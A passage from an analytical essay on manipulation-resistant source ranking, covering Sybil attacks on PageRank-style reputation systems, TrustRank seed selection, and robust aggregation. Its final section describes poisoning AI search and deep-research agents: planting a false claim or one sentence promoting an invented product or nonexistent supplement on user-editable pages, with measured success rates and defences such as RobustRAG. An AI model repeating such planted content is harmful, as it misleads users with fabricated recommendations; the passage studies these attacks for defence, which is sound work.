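Starting from chosen sources doesn't prevent manipulation by itself either. Under PageRank with a seed set, a spammer who has some outside links can still multiply their effect by having their own sites link back to each other, as in the link farm. With one extra site, a score of x from outside becomes x/(1 − α²), or 3.6x when α = 0.85. *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) simulated attacks like this on EigenTrust, a version of PageRank for file-sharing networks in which the managers choose the trusted users. With 50 false accounts, attackers more than doubled their reputations.

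Traupman also tested another attack, in which the attacker builds up false accounts, uses them to cheat other people, and then discards them. On average, the accounts of attackers who belonged to the trusted set had nine times the reputation of other attackers' accounts. Traupman calls the power of these trusted users an invitation to corruption. So using a trusted set changes who can manipulate the procedure, and the designer has to worry about the people in that set.

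### What this implies for the designer

The copying theorem shows that when anyone can create as many identities as they like, the pattern of signals isn't enough to rank sources securely. A secure ranking needs some other input, but the theorem doesn't specify what that input is or who supplies it. The designer's opinion about which sources are accurate is only one possibility.

A search engine could start from the sites that each user already trusts. Rankings would then depend on each user's own judgement, and the designer wouldn't have to judge any of the sites. PathRank protects a user from forged links, but if she mistakenly trusts a site that says a raw-food diet cures diabetes, the procedure will pass her trust on to whatever that site recommends.

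New users are a harder case because they haven't yet said whom they trust. The designer has to give them a default seed, and many of them will never change it. The designer has therefore chosen the seed for those users, though not necessarily for its accuracy.

A procedure can achieve quite a lot without a common starting point. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, criticises existing systems for often relying on secrecy, low stakes or side information about who is malicious. He proposes a protocol for a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at the same time, including groups with incompatible tastes, and the worst-case loss to each user doesn't grow with the size of the community. This is close to what one would want from neutrality between camps. But the guarantee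 depends on people returning to make new decisions, which doesn't describe someone who looks up diabetes advice once.

The alternative is to charge for new identities, so that copies are no longer free. Loiseau's slides include a simple model of a marketplace in which two traders who cooperate get 1 each, while a trader who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, a gain of 1. If traders can cheat, drop their names and return as new users, reputation doesn't deter them. An entry fee slightly above 1 does, because they have to pay it again to return. Whoever sets the fee doesn't need to know which traders are honest, but honest newcomers have to pay it too.

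Newcomers also suffer if there is no fee. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) summarises a paper on cheap pseudonyms by Friedman and Resnick. They showed that when people can change their names for free, the community has to distrust everyone who is new, which is wasteful. They propose free pseudonyms that owners can't replace and describe how to issue them with standard cryptography, but somebody still has to check that each person gets only one.

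"Proof of personhood" schemes try to do that. In a pseudonym party, people gather in person and each receives one token. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two. This meets Douceur's conditions, since everyone has exactly one body and the organisers test all the bodies at once.

For web sources, costly identities solve only part of the problem, because they don't stop a charity from paying a hundred real bloggers for links. All of them would pass the test. Traupman also thought it unclear whether fees could be high enough to stop cheating without discouraging honest users. A fee favours whoever has more money. If one camp in a dispute about diet sells supplements and the other consists of hobbyists, a fee of $500 per site would burden the hobbyists more. In the terms used earlier, the designer could abstain from judging any source and keep the procedure symmetric,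 but the burden would probably not be even.

Choosing the starting source at random avoids judging which sources are reliable, but it fails if anyone can easily create many accounts. An attacker who controls 90% of the accounts has a 90% chance of controlling the starting source.

### Limiting the gain

Because complete protection has such serious drawbacks, later work mostly examines how much an attacker can gain for a given amount of honest effort. Much of it concerns file-sharing networks, where members upload files for one another and use scores to decide whom to serve.

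False identities are more useful in file-sharing networks than in web search. A website's owner mainly wants one site to rank highly, but each false account in a file-sharing network can spend its own score on downloads. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, argued that this makes full protection impossible even when each member scores the others from its own point of view. Suppose a newcomer, Kim, uploads files for Jo, and Jo's truthful report of this raises Ian's score for Kim. If Jo instead creates a false account and makes the same report about it, Ian can distinguish it from Kim only by name. If his scores don't depend on names, the false account must therefore score as high as Kim would have. Jo can use it to download from Ian until its score runs out, then create another.

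So a personal starting point doesn't help if the person treats everyone else alike and believes their reports. Ian could ignore reports and rely only on his own experience, but in a large network he would know almost nobody.

Stannat and colleagues found a mistake in the theorem. Seuken and Parkes had assumed that the attack required no work, but Jo must first have done some work for Ian, or her reports would carry no weight. Once that work is counted, the attack in the proof no longer shows that she can get an unlimited return on it. Seuken and Parkes agreed in correspondence. The impossibility result does hold under stronger assumptions, roughly that a member's reports keep their full effect however many accounts she reports on, whether side by side or in a chain.

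By then Seuken and Parkes had treated the trade-off more carefully in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (2014). In their example, a member who has done 10 units of work invents three accounts, each of which has supposedly done 10 units for her. If the network fully trusts anyone she refers, the three accounts can together claim up to 30 units. The paper proves that such strong transitive trust always allows attacks with unlimited returns. A weaker form can prevent these, but some smaller attacks always remain. The model assumes a trusted centre that computes the scores and a tiny cost for each new account. Without that cost, an attacker could create endless accounts and use them to collect the small favours that members do for strangers.

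Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, accept that attackers will gain something, but try to cap the gain. They require the ratio of the false accounts' reputation to the reputation the attacker earned through real contributions to stay below some constant, however many accounts the attacker adds. One way to do this is to let trust fade with distance. If each step passes on half of the trust, an endless chain of false accounts behind a real one collects 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on of the real account's trust, which never adds up to more than the real account had.

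The method was tested on more than 150 weeks of interactions in MakerDAO, an organisation that cryptocurrency users run jointly. Discounts for distance and for how an account connects to the rest of the network gave good protection. Letting old reputation expire, as other systems do, made attacks more effective.

MeritRank relies on the assumption that every link from an honest member to the attacker reflects a real contribution. This might be reasonable where members review one another's work, but it is false on the web, where honest sites link to honeypots and bloggers sell links. If the attacker can buy links, the cap limits only how far he can multiply the trust they give him. Someone still has to find the bought links, and that requires the judgements about conduct discussed in the last section.

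Nasrulin and colleagues also conjecture that a reputation system can't cover every kind of contribution, do without trusted parties and fully resist false identities all at once. They support this by reviewing three existing approaches, but they don't prove it. Cryptographic proofs, for example, can show without a trusted party that a computer stored a file, but they don't work for most human contributions. It is hard to see how such a proof could show that a clinic's advice is correct.

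Prost's paper, dated November 2026, takes a different approach, which is to combine several signals and score each author by the lowest. An author who wants to cheat then has to raise all of the weak signals at once. Suppose the honest signals are x₁, …, xₙ, and that there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, adding up to 1, such that no way of gaming the system raises the weighted average of the signals by more than it costs. After the author spends c on gaming, the lowest signal can't exceed the weighted average, which can't exceed Σwᵢxᵢ + c. So

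net gain ≤ Σwᵢxᵢ − min(xᵢ)

Suppose an author's honest signals are 6, 6 and 2, and equal weights satisfy the condition. After costs, the author can gain at most 2.67 by gaming, which is the average signal (4.67) minus the lowest (2). Under the same weights, an author with three equal signals gains nothing. Prost proves that in his linear model, either weights satisfying the condition exist or some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs. In the second case, gaming is profitable even if the procedure takes the minimum signal.

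This result is attractive for a designer who doesn't want to judge authors, since she only has to choose good signals. But she also has to know how gaming affects each signal, and the proposed limits on how fast accounts can act only work if new identities are hard to obtain. Prost hasn't built the system, and he tested the scoring on synthetic data. False accounts and collusion rings lost rank beyond small intensities, but rank also tracked quality less closely among honest accounts. In the simulations, criticisms of published work were rarely settled because the necessary evidence was seldom available, which may also be a problem for other systems that rely on disputes about accuracy resolving themselves.

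### How much trusted input is enough

Most of these results are about who gains from false links. A designer may care more about whether the procedure gives a correct answer, which depends on how many of the sources are honest.

Suppose seven websites list the daily dose of a drug, and the correct dose is 50 mg. Four honest sites give 49, 50, 51 and 52 mg, and three manipulated sites give 1,000 mg. The average is about 457 mg, which is dangerous, but the median is 52 mg. If the manipulated sites give 0 instead, the median is 49 mg. Whatever the three sites give, the median stays within the range of the honest answers, and the designer doesn't have to know which sites are honest.

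Now let a fourth site join the manipulators, leaving honest answers of 49, 50 and 51. The median is 1,000.

Replacing the median with a more sophisticated procedure doesn't help once honest sources are no longer a majority. Suppose three sites give the dose as 50 and three others give it as 80. The first three could be honest and the dose 50, or the last three could be honest and the dose 80. The six answers are the same in both cases, so any procedure that uses only those answers must be wrong in at least one case. This is related to the copying argument, but here the attackers imitate an honest group instead of a whole graph.

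The limit of one half also depends on being able to count separate sources. If new identities are free, an attacker can keep registering sites until it controls more than half of them. The median therefore resists manipulation only if Douceur's problem has already been solved.

A procedure can still be useful when most sources are dishonest if it may give more than one answer. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study a dataset in which only a fraction α of the points is genuine and an adversary may have chosen all the others. In their approach, which they call list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth with high probability.

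If honest sources agree exactly and at least 10 out of 100 sources are honest, the correct answer has at least 10 supporters. No more than ten different answers can have that many, so the list can be short. In general it needs about 1/α entries, where α is the fraction of sources that are honest. Groups are much harder to find in real data, which are noisier and may have thousands of dimensions. Charikar and colleagues consider estimating an average when honest points have a spread of at most σ in any direction. Their list has length proportional to 1/α, and one entry is within roughly σ/√α of the truth, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. This is about 2σ when a quarter of the data is honest and about 10σ when one per cent is, which may be too imprecise to be useful.

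Someone then has to choose from the list, which takes only a small set of verified data. Suppose there are ten candidates, each of which classifies thousands of health claims as true or false, and the nine false candidates are each wrong about half of the claims. Checking a random claim has a one in two chance of ruling out a given false candidate. The probability that it passes ten checks is 1 in 1,024, so the chance that any of the nine does is below 1%. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of sources.

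An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016), works out how much checking a manager would have to do in a crowdsourcing project. There are n workers and n items to rate. A fraction α of the workers rate reliably and the rest may say anything, even if they are the majority and cooperate with one another. The manager wants to collect almost all of the good items while letting in at most a fraction ε of bad ones. If a fraction β of the items is good, then up to constants and logarithmic factors

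the manager must rate about 1/(βε²) items, and each worker about 1/(βα³ε⁴)

If half of the items are good and the manager tolerates 10% bad ones, her share is about 200 items, whether there are a million items in total or a billion. Each worker's share is much larger, at about 1.3 million ratings if a quarter of the workers are reliable. These figures are worst-case guarantees, and an actual project might need far fewer ratings, but taken literally the theorem is useful only for projects with over a million items.

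The manager in this model does judge quality, though she rates individual items rather than workers and needn't know in advance which workers are reliable. Her few ratings determine which group of workers the procedure relies on for all the other items. The guarantee also measures correctness against her ratings, so if she believes that a raw-food diet cures type 1 diabetes, the procedure will try to select workers who agree with her.

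## Experiments with hand-picked sets of trusted sites

In TrustRank, a web search method by Gyöngyi and colleagues, a person checks a small number of sites for spam, and trust then spreads along links from the sites that pass. The method gives up symmetry, meaning that it no longer ranks sites by the pattern of links alone, since no useful symmetric ranking can withstand people who copy sources at will. But somebody has to choose the trusted sites, and that choice could bring in the opinions that counting links was meant to keep out.

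### How TrustRank works

TrustRank relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to spam, because people who write useful pages have little reason to. "Good" here means roughly "not spam". The method has four steps.

1. The designer ranks all sites by how useful they would be as seeds. One way is to reverse every link and run PageRank on the result, which gives high scores to sites from which a reader could reach many others. Gyöngyi and colleagues call this inverse PageRank.
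2. A person examines the sites at the top of the list and labels each one good or spam.
3. The designer gives the static score only to the good seeds, so an unlinked farm page has nothing to pass on.
4. The designer runs the PageRank formula as usual, and trust gets thinner further from the seeds.

The paper illustrates the method with a web of seven pages, where pages 1 to 4 are good and pages 5 to 7 are spam. Inverse PageRank selects pages 2, 4 and 5 as candidate seeds, and the human judge rejects page 5. The good pages then score 0, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.15, and the spam pages score 0.13, 0.05 and 0.05. Page 1 scores 0 because no page links to it. Page 5 scores higher than page 3, a good page, because one of the trusted seeds links to page 5.

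### How 31 million sites became 178 seeds

Gyöngyi and colleagues tried the method on the August 2003 index of AltaVista, then a major search engine. They grouped several billion pages into 31 million sites, ranked the sites by inverse PageRank and looked at the top 25,000.

Many of the highest-ranked sites were spam. Spammers had copied the whole Open Directory, a human-edited catalogue of the web, so their copies linked to a great many sites. To remove the copies quickly, the researchers dropped every site that wasn't listed in a major web directory, which left about 7,900. They sampled the dropped sites and found very few reputable ones.

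They then examined the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178. A site had to be free of spam and have a clearly identifiable authority, such as a government body, university or company, in control of its contents. They justify the second requirement by saying that such sites are less likely to deteriorate. They don't report how many of the other 1,072 sites failed each test.

The judge was the paper's first author. The researchers had wanted an expert from a search company but couldn't find one who had time, so he watched such experts at work and copied their methods. The researchers acknowledge that this raises a question of bias.

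The steps involve different kinds of judgement:

| Step | Ground for the choice | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rank sites by inverse PageRank | How much of the web a reader can reach from the site | Convenience |
| Require a directory listing | A quick way to remove copied directories | Convenience, though it borrows the opinions of the directories' editors |
| Reject spam | Signs that the site tries to deceive search engines | Conduct |
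| Require an identifiable authority | The site is likely to stay good | Convenience, mixed with an opinion about which kinds of source to rely on |
| Spread trust along links | Good sites seldom link to spam | A general assumption about links |

The spam check does seem to have tested sites' conduct. When the judge later graded a separate sample, he counted 13 sites that existed only to receive clicks on banner ads as good because they showed no sign of spamming, although he thought they had no useful content.

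The authority requirement is harder to classify. It expresses the belief that institutions are safer to trust than individuals, but by the test proposed earlier, it isn't a reliability judgement about any particular site. A ministry that published bad dietary advice would still qualify, while an accurate site run by one diabetic in her spare time would not. A designer could therefore hold the belief about institutions and still abstain. But the result is hard to call evenly burdened, since all trust on the web now starts from institutions.

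Directory editors choose sites partly for their content, so using directory listings to select the seed set brings in some of the editors' views about quality, even if the researchers had none of their own.

### What TrustRank achieved, and who paid for it

To test the method, the researchers sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 buckets, each holding 5% of the total score. The first bucket had 86 sites and the last had 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each bucket and had the same judge grade them. They then made TrustRank buckets of the same sizes.

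Nearly 20% of the usable sample sites in PageRank's second bucket were spam, and the share reached 50% in buckets 9 and 10. TrustRank's top five buckets contained almost no spam. Under TrustRank, spam sites from PageRank's second bucket fell seven buckets on average, while good sites mostly stayed where they were.

This is an impressive result for 178 seeds, but it holds mainly for the top-ranked sites. If a search engine kept only the first ten TrustRank buckets, 86% of the sample sites it kept would be good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and it would discard 45% of the good sites. The grading also came from the person who had judged spam throughout the project. The experiment therefore shows that trust flows from sites he approved of to other sites he would approve of. It doesn't show whether another judge would have agreed or whether the top sites were accurate.

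The judge could not grade 43 of the 1,000 sample sites, mainly East Asian ones for which he had no English translation, and the researchers left these out of the results. The same difficulty presumably affected the choice of seeds, because he couldn't certify a site he couldn't read. If so, sites in those languages could gain trust only through links from sites he could read.

More than 13 million sites, or 43% of the total, had no incoming links and so got a TrustRank score of zero. Gyöngyi and colleagues don't think this matters much, since these sites were already tied for last place under PageRank. That seems right, but TrustRank does more harm to sites whose only incoming links come from sites that can't be reached from the seeds. A few hundred beekeepers' sites that link to one another would have respectable PageRank scores. Under TrustRank they score zero, like a spam farm, until a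 site that can be reached from a seed links to them.

### Whether other seeds would have changed the ranking

Gyöngyi and colleagues compared finding candidates by inverse PageRank with taking the sites with the highest PageRank, but only on artificial webs, where inverse PageRank did slightly better. On the real web, they report results for one seed set.

A small community can gain or lose a great deal of trust through the choice of a single seed. In the first section's example of two isolated diet camps, only the 100 sites of the first camp link to one another. With no seed in either camp, TrustRank scores all 200 sites zero. If one of the 178 seeds belonged to the first camp, it would bring in 1/178 of all the trust on the web, and none of this would leave the camp. The camp's sites would then average 1/17,800 each, at least 1,700 times the average across all 31 million sites. The second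 camp's sites would still score zero. Real camps are less isolated than this, and links from outside would reduce the effect.

The nearest thing to an experiment on this came from Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank*, two years after the original paper. They point out that TrustRank favours whichever communities have the most seeds. If m seeds divide into topics with m₁, m₂, … seeds each, and tᵢ is the list of scores that the seeds of topic i would produce alone, then the TrustRank scores are

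t = (m₁/m)·t₁ + (m₂/m)·t₂ + …

If a seed set has 90 sites about sport and 10 about image processing, 90% of the trust comes from the sports sites. A spammer who tricks one sports site into linking to his site may then outrank honest sites about image processing.

Their remedy is to compute the scores for each topic separately and add them up without the weights, so that sport and image processing count equally. They tested it on about 350,000 Swiss sites, using 20,005 seeds from a web directory with 20 topics. A Swiss search engine supplied a list of 3,589 known spam sites. PageRank left 90 of these in its top ten buckets, TrustRank left 58 and the topical version left 42. Several further refinements reduced the number to 33.

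Wu and colleagues also split the seeds ten times into random groups of the same sizes as the topics, a check that is more informative about sensitivity than their main result. The seeds were the same every time, but those in small groups counted for more. The number of spam sites in the top ten buckets ranged from 46 to 74, and in three of the ten trials it was higher than with plain TrustRank. In another test they kept only the seeds with high PageRank scores, and the topical version's count rose from 42 to 54.

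So even with 20,000 seeds, their choice and weighting can make a visible difference at the top of the ranking. Further down, they mattered less. The total number of buckets by which spam sites fell varied by only about 2% between the random splits. All of these figures count spam, so they don't measure how often two honest sites changed places, which is what a site owner who suspects bias would want to know.

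Because the seeds came from a directory, the 95 known spam sites listed in it served as trusted seeds. A bigger seed set didn't guarantee coverage. In a second experiment, on 65 million pages, Wu and colleagues used 194,000 seed pages and still left about 80% of the web they were ranking unreached.

Giving each topic equal weight is also a choice. Wu and colleagues concede that it promotes spam as well as honest sites in small communities. More importantly for neutrality, a single topic can contain opposing camps. Both sides of the diet dispute would probably be listed under health, and if the directory's editors had included forty sites from one side and two from the other, the topical method would not correct that imbalance. A designer could split the seeds by camp instead, but she would first have to decide which camps exist and which deserve an equal share, and she might not want to give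 one to people who think insulin is a hoax.

### How much weight the chosen few should get

EigenTrust, a file-sharing method that Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003, uses nearly the same formula as TrustRank. It replaces seed sites with pre-trusted users, and links with the ratings that people give each other after a transaction. As in PageRank, a constant α sets how much of a score comes from other participants. The method assumes that people who deal honestly also rate others honestly. A pre-trusted user therefore has to both send genuine files and rate others well, and an operator who picks someone for sending genuine files is also deciding whose ratings will count.

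Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012), in *Flow-based reputation*, tested how much this choice matters, using a related formula that also includes negative ratings. They simulated a marketplace of 1,000 users, each with a fixed level of honesty. About 30% of possible pairs had dealt with each other and rated each other accurately to within 0.1. The researchers then varied the number of pre-trusted users.

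They found that scores come out close to a simple average,

score ≈ (1 − α) · (operator's opinion) + α · (what the ratings alone would give)

With α at 0.9, adding someone to the pre-trusted set raised that person's score by about 0.1. It hardly changed anyone else's score and only occasionally changed the ranking.

This is much more reassuring than the calculation about diet camps, but I expect it to apply only in groups where people have rated many of the other members.

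In the simulation, every user had ratings from hundreds of others, and anyone not yet rated counted as neutral, so users could get a decent score without a pre-trusted friend. The web is far sparser. Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) mapped about 50 million web domains in *CrediBench* and found only about one in two million of the possible links between them. Under TrustRank, a site that can't be reached by following links from a seed scores zero whatever the value of α.

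Simone and colleagues also simulated attacks. In one, an attacker among 200 users created 200 false accounts to slander another user, who lost about 60% of his reputation. Raising the number of pre-trusted users from 10 to 100 helped a little. It also helped against attackers who promoted themselves, which contradicts EigenTrust's advice to choose very few pre-trusted users. When the attacker was himself pre-trusted, the larger set gave less protection against self-promotion and none against slander.

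Lowering α gave much better protection because it shifts weight from all ratings, including forged ones, to the operator's opinion. Simone and colleagues warn against setting α too low in case the operator has trusted the wrong people. A high α makes mistakes about pre-trusted users nearly harmless but forged ratings more powerful. In this model, the designer gets resistance to manipulation largely by relying more on her own judgement, by an amount that can be calculated from the formula.

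### Seeds chosen for reliability

TrustRank's judge checked whether sites were spam. Other researchers have since used similar methods with seed sites that professional raters had chosen for accuracy. In those cases, the raters judge reliability at the start, and the links only extend their judgement to other sites.

Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, collected 103 million news articles and recorded how some 17,000 English-language news sites linked to one another. Their labels came from Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard, which rate news sites, from Wikipedia's list of sources its editors have discussed, and from lists of fake-news sites. In one of their two best methods, the score of a site s is

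ρ(s) = r(s) + γ · Σ P(s′, s) · ρ(s′)

where r(s) is 1 for a site with a reliable label, −1 for one with an unreliable label and 0 for the rest. P(s′, s) is the share of the links from s′ that go to s. This is close to TrustRank, except that distrust spreads as well as trust.

The method worked best with γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a label two links away has at most 9% of its original weight, compared with 72% at TrustRank's 0.85. Labels seem useful for judging a site's immediate neighbours but not much use for more distant sites, so the method helps little with a news site that has no labelled neighbours.

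When Burdisso and colleagues hid a fifth of the labels at a time and predicted them from the others, this method was right 82% of the time. Calling every site reliable would have been right 77% of the time. They also compared their scores with NewsGuard's for 85 sites. The rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.80 when the scores were calculated using those sites' own labels and 0.67 when they weren't. Ordinary PageRank, which uses no labels, had a correlation of 0.54.

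So the raters' judgements spread through links to some extent, but much of the agreement was available without them. Small decisions about the labels also matter. In the main test the researchers counted "mixed" sites as unreliable, and these made up two thirds of the unreliable group. They included sites on which Wikipedia's editors had reached no consensus, so those sites started with a score of −1 and lowered the scores of the sites they linked to.

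Burdisso and colleagues describe their algorithms as robust to political and religious bias because the algorithms ignore content and language. The formula does ignore both, but the labels come from people who read the content. The researchers checked whether the results held up when they built the link network from different months of news. They kept the labels fixed, so the check doesn't show how another rater's labels would have affected the results.

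*Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (Carragher, Williams and Carley, 2024) gives better evidence that seeds influence the results. Carragher and colleagues searched for unknown misinformation sites, starting from 1,179 news sites labelled unreliable. They identified 270 "link schemes", sites that together sent huge numbers of links to the labelled ones. They then followed the schemes' other links and used classifiers to pick out about 2,000 candidates. Of 200 sampled candidates, 42% weren't news sites, but 83% of the news sites in the sample were unreliable.

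About 90% of the original sites were based in the United States, as were 80% of the new ones. The new sites also leaned heavily to the extreme right, like the unreliable sites on the original list. Carragher and colleagues conclude that the process is heavily biased towards its seeds. They may be right, but the new sites' politics are weak evidence for this, because the last classifier kept only sites it classed as politically extreme. Most such sites may also really be American and right-wing. A second search starting from a European or left-wing list would help to separate these explanations.

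In a companion paper, *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions*, Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024) propose removing link schemes from the web graph before computing PageRank. Their principles were that a site should be penalised only for what it controls and that the method shouldn't depend on reliability labels. On a graph of 93.9 million domains, removing the schemes lowered the PageRank of unreliable news sites by 10% and that of reliable ones by 2%.

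By the earlier test, this rule contains a judgement of reliability as well as conduct, because the method recognises a link scheme partly by its links going disproportionately to sites labelled unreliable. If two link farms behaved identically, but one served florists and the other served conspiracy sites, the method would catch only the second. If the raters changed their minds about the conspiracy sites, that link farm would no longer qualify either. Carragher and colleagues partly remove this judgement with a refined definition, which looks for sites that send masses of links, with little context, to clients in unrelated lines of business.

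CrediBench, a larger successor to this work, uses links, page text and changes over time to predict how credible a domain is. Kondrup and colleagues combine ratings from six expert sources into one score between 0 and 1 for each of 11,520 domains. Their best model reduces the average error from 0.162 to 0.107. Merging the ratings makes a model less dependent on any one rater, but it also hides the disagreements between raters, where the choice of rater would matter.

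The same project has a second set of 662,575 domains with yes-or-no labels, on which accuracy rose from 56% to 85%. Most of these labels come from lists of phishing sites, which imitate other sites to steal passwords, and fewer than 5,000 concern misinformation. Accuracy on this set therefore mostly measures how well a model recognises fraud, and a model could score well while being poor at telling good journalism from bad.

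CrediBench mainly compares kinds of input, not rival raters. Comparing the raters would not take much work now, because Burdisso and colleagues have released their data and code, including 4,138 labels from Media Bias/Fact Check and 553 from Wikipedia. Somebody could spread each set of labels separately over the same links and count how many of the 17,000 news sites change from reliable to unreliable.

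## Experiments with AI systems that search and cite

An AI system that answers questions from the web, such as ChatGPT with search or Google's AI Overviews, turns the question into search queries, reads some of the pages a search engine returns and cites a few of them. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and most of the defences below have RAG in their names. How much the system relies on a source depends on the search engine's ranking, the preferences the model acquired in training and any instructions the developer has written. The system therefore relies on some sites more than others even if its developer has never drawn up a list of trusted sites.

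In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily he could get a false claim into AI systems' answers. As he describes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a championship he had invented. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Presumably nobody else had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists, so no other page contradicted his. We can therefore learn little from the test about subjects like diabetes, where other pages would contradict a false one.

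### Planted text on pages that anyone can edit

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested deep-research agents on topics with many competing pages. These agents run many searches and write a long report with citations. Three of them (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) are open systems, so the researchers could intercept their search results. For OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, they only counted citations, because an attack would have meant posting false text on the live web.

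The 176 questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling a cable subscription or finding a good brunch, where people often want advice from other users and manipulation could be profitable. Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the open agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-written page for two or more questions, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products. User-written pages made up 12% of Gemini's citations but only 3 of OpenAI's 748. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's system rarely finds such pages or finds them but doesn't cite them.

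Zhang and colleagues then altered the search results before the agent received them. For each topic, they took the user-written page that the agent retrieved most often and added one sentence recommending an invented business or product.

| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieved the altered page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| The report cited the altered page | 61% | 55% | 34% |
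| The report named the invented product | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| The report named it, counting only runs that retrieved the page | 51% | 49% | 38% |

The paper's abstract describes the last row as a citation rate, but the detailed results show that it is the rate at which the agent names the product after retrieving the page.

Co-STORM did badly because it puts every search snippet it receives into its notes. OmniThink keeps only the passages most similar to each section's subject, which filtered out some of the planted text. Once the agents had retrieved the page, they named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in at most 30%. Burying the planted text in a full Reddit thread gave the agents little protection. Even when the planted text made up less than 4% of what the agent retrieved, the agents named the product in 30%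 to 53% of the reports where they had seen it.

After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of forums about medical supplements reported that people were already trying this on their pages. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran another 460 questions based on posts in such forums. In 10% of its reports, Co-STORM recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

### Blocking sites, screening text and checking claims

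Blocking eight sites with user-written content stopped the attack, since those were the sites Zhang and colleagues had targeted. They tested for side effects only on Co-STORM. With the sites blocked, its reports cited an average of 12.9 sources instead of 14.9, and their quality, as graded by another model, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They conclude that blocking degrades the reports. The drop in grades is tiny, but they point out that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes, so the test could easily miss the loss of a useful first-hand account.

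This defence judges a class of source. A nurse who has answered questions on a diabetes forum for ten years gets the same treatment as someone paid to promote a fake cure. The designer has decided how far to rely on everyone in the class without looking at what either of them wrote, and the nurse can do nothing to change that. I would call this a judgement about the reliability of the whole class, though the designer might say that she objects only to how easily strangers can add text. The burden falls unevenly on people who have experience but no institution to publish it for them.

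Screening instead examines individual pieces of text. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect planted text by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is to a language model. Such filters can catch the garbled text that some older attacks produce. But the planted sentences were smoother than what real users write, so a filter that discards odd wording would have removed the genuine comments first. Even a filter that flagged smooth writing would have picked out the planted snippet from a pair of one planted and one genuine snippet only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

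A satisfied customer and a paid promoter can write the same sentence. The promoter's sentence is manipulation because of where it came from, which the text doesn't show. A forum's moderators can see an account's history, so they are better placed to judge conduct than an agent that sees one snippet. Zhang and colleagues also considered having a second model read everything the agent retrieves. They estimate that this would take 33% to 61% more model calls, but didn't test whether it would work.

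They found that checking the finished report didn't work either. Reports with planted text closely resembled clean reports on the same question, more closely than clean reports on different questions within a topic resembled each other. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two reports on the same question would be expected to be more alike. A better baseline would have been the similarity between two clean reports on the same question. In practice, though, a designer wouldn't have a clean report to compare with.

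None of these checks tests whether the recommended restaurant exists. Some other defences do judge claims, by comparing what the agent retrieves with what the model already believes. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, object that this works poorly when the model knows little about the subject, which is when it most needs to search. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) describes a system that instead picks out a premise the answer depends on and searches for further evidence, a record that would settle it. This improved the rate of safe, correct answers by 14.6 percentage points, but on only 48 test cases. The system did better on 8, worse on 1 and the same on 39. It also has to trust the record it finds, so it still needs some way to choose between sources.

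### Taking the majority answer

A designer can also limit how much any one page can change the answer, as taking the median did for drug doses. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each page separately, so a bad page can't affect how the model reads the others.

For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. Suppose it retrieves ten pages and an attacker controls one. If six of the other nine pages support answer A and three support B, the attacker can raise B's total only to four. The answer is safe if its lead among the honest pages is greater than the number of bad pages. Free text is harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords, at most once per page,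 and has the model write its final answer using only the words that enough pages support.

With one bad page in ten, Xiang and colleagues' defence, RobustRAG, guaranteed a correct answer to about 70% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer ones. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes on the page, even if he knows how the defence works. RobustRAG did much better than these figures suggest against the attacks the researchers tried. The attacker got his chosen answer at most 15% of the time, compared with up to 100% against an undefended system. The guarantee disappeared when five of the ten pages were bad, as it must once honest sources are no longer a majority.

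How much accuracy RobustRAG loses depends on the task. In the original tests, accuracy on short questions mostly changed by a few points, while scores for written biographies with one model fell from 78 out of 100 to between 63 and 71. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) measured larger losses in *ReliabilityRAG*, a paper that shares three authors with the RobustRAG paper. With no attack under way, the keyword version was 6 to 10 points less accurate than an undefended system on one set of short questions, and 14 to 20 points worse on biographies. RobustRAG also took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long to answer, depending on the version and the task.

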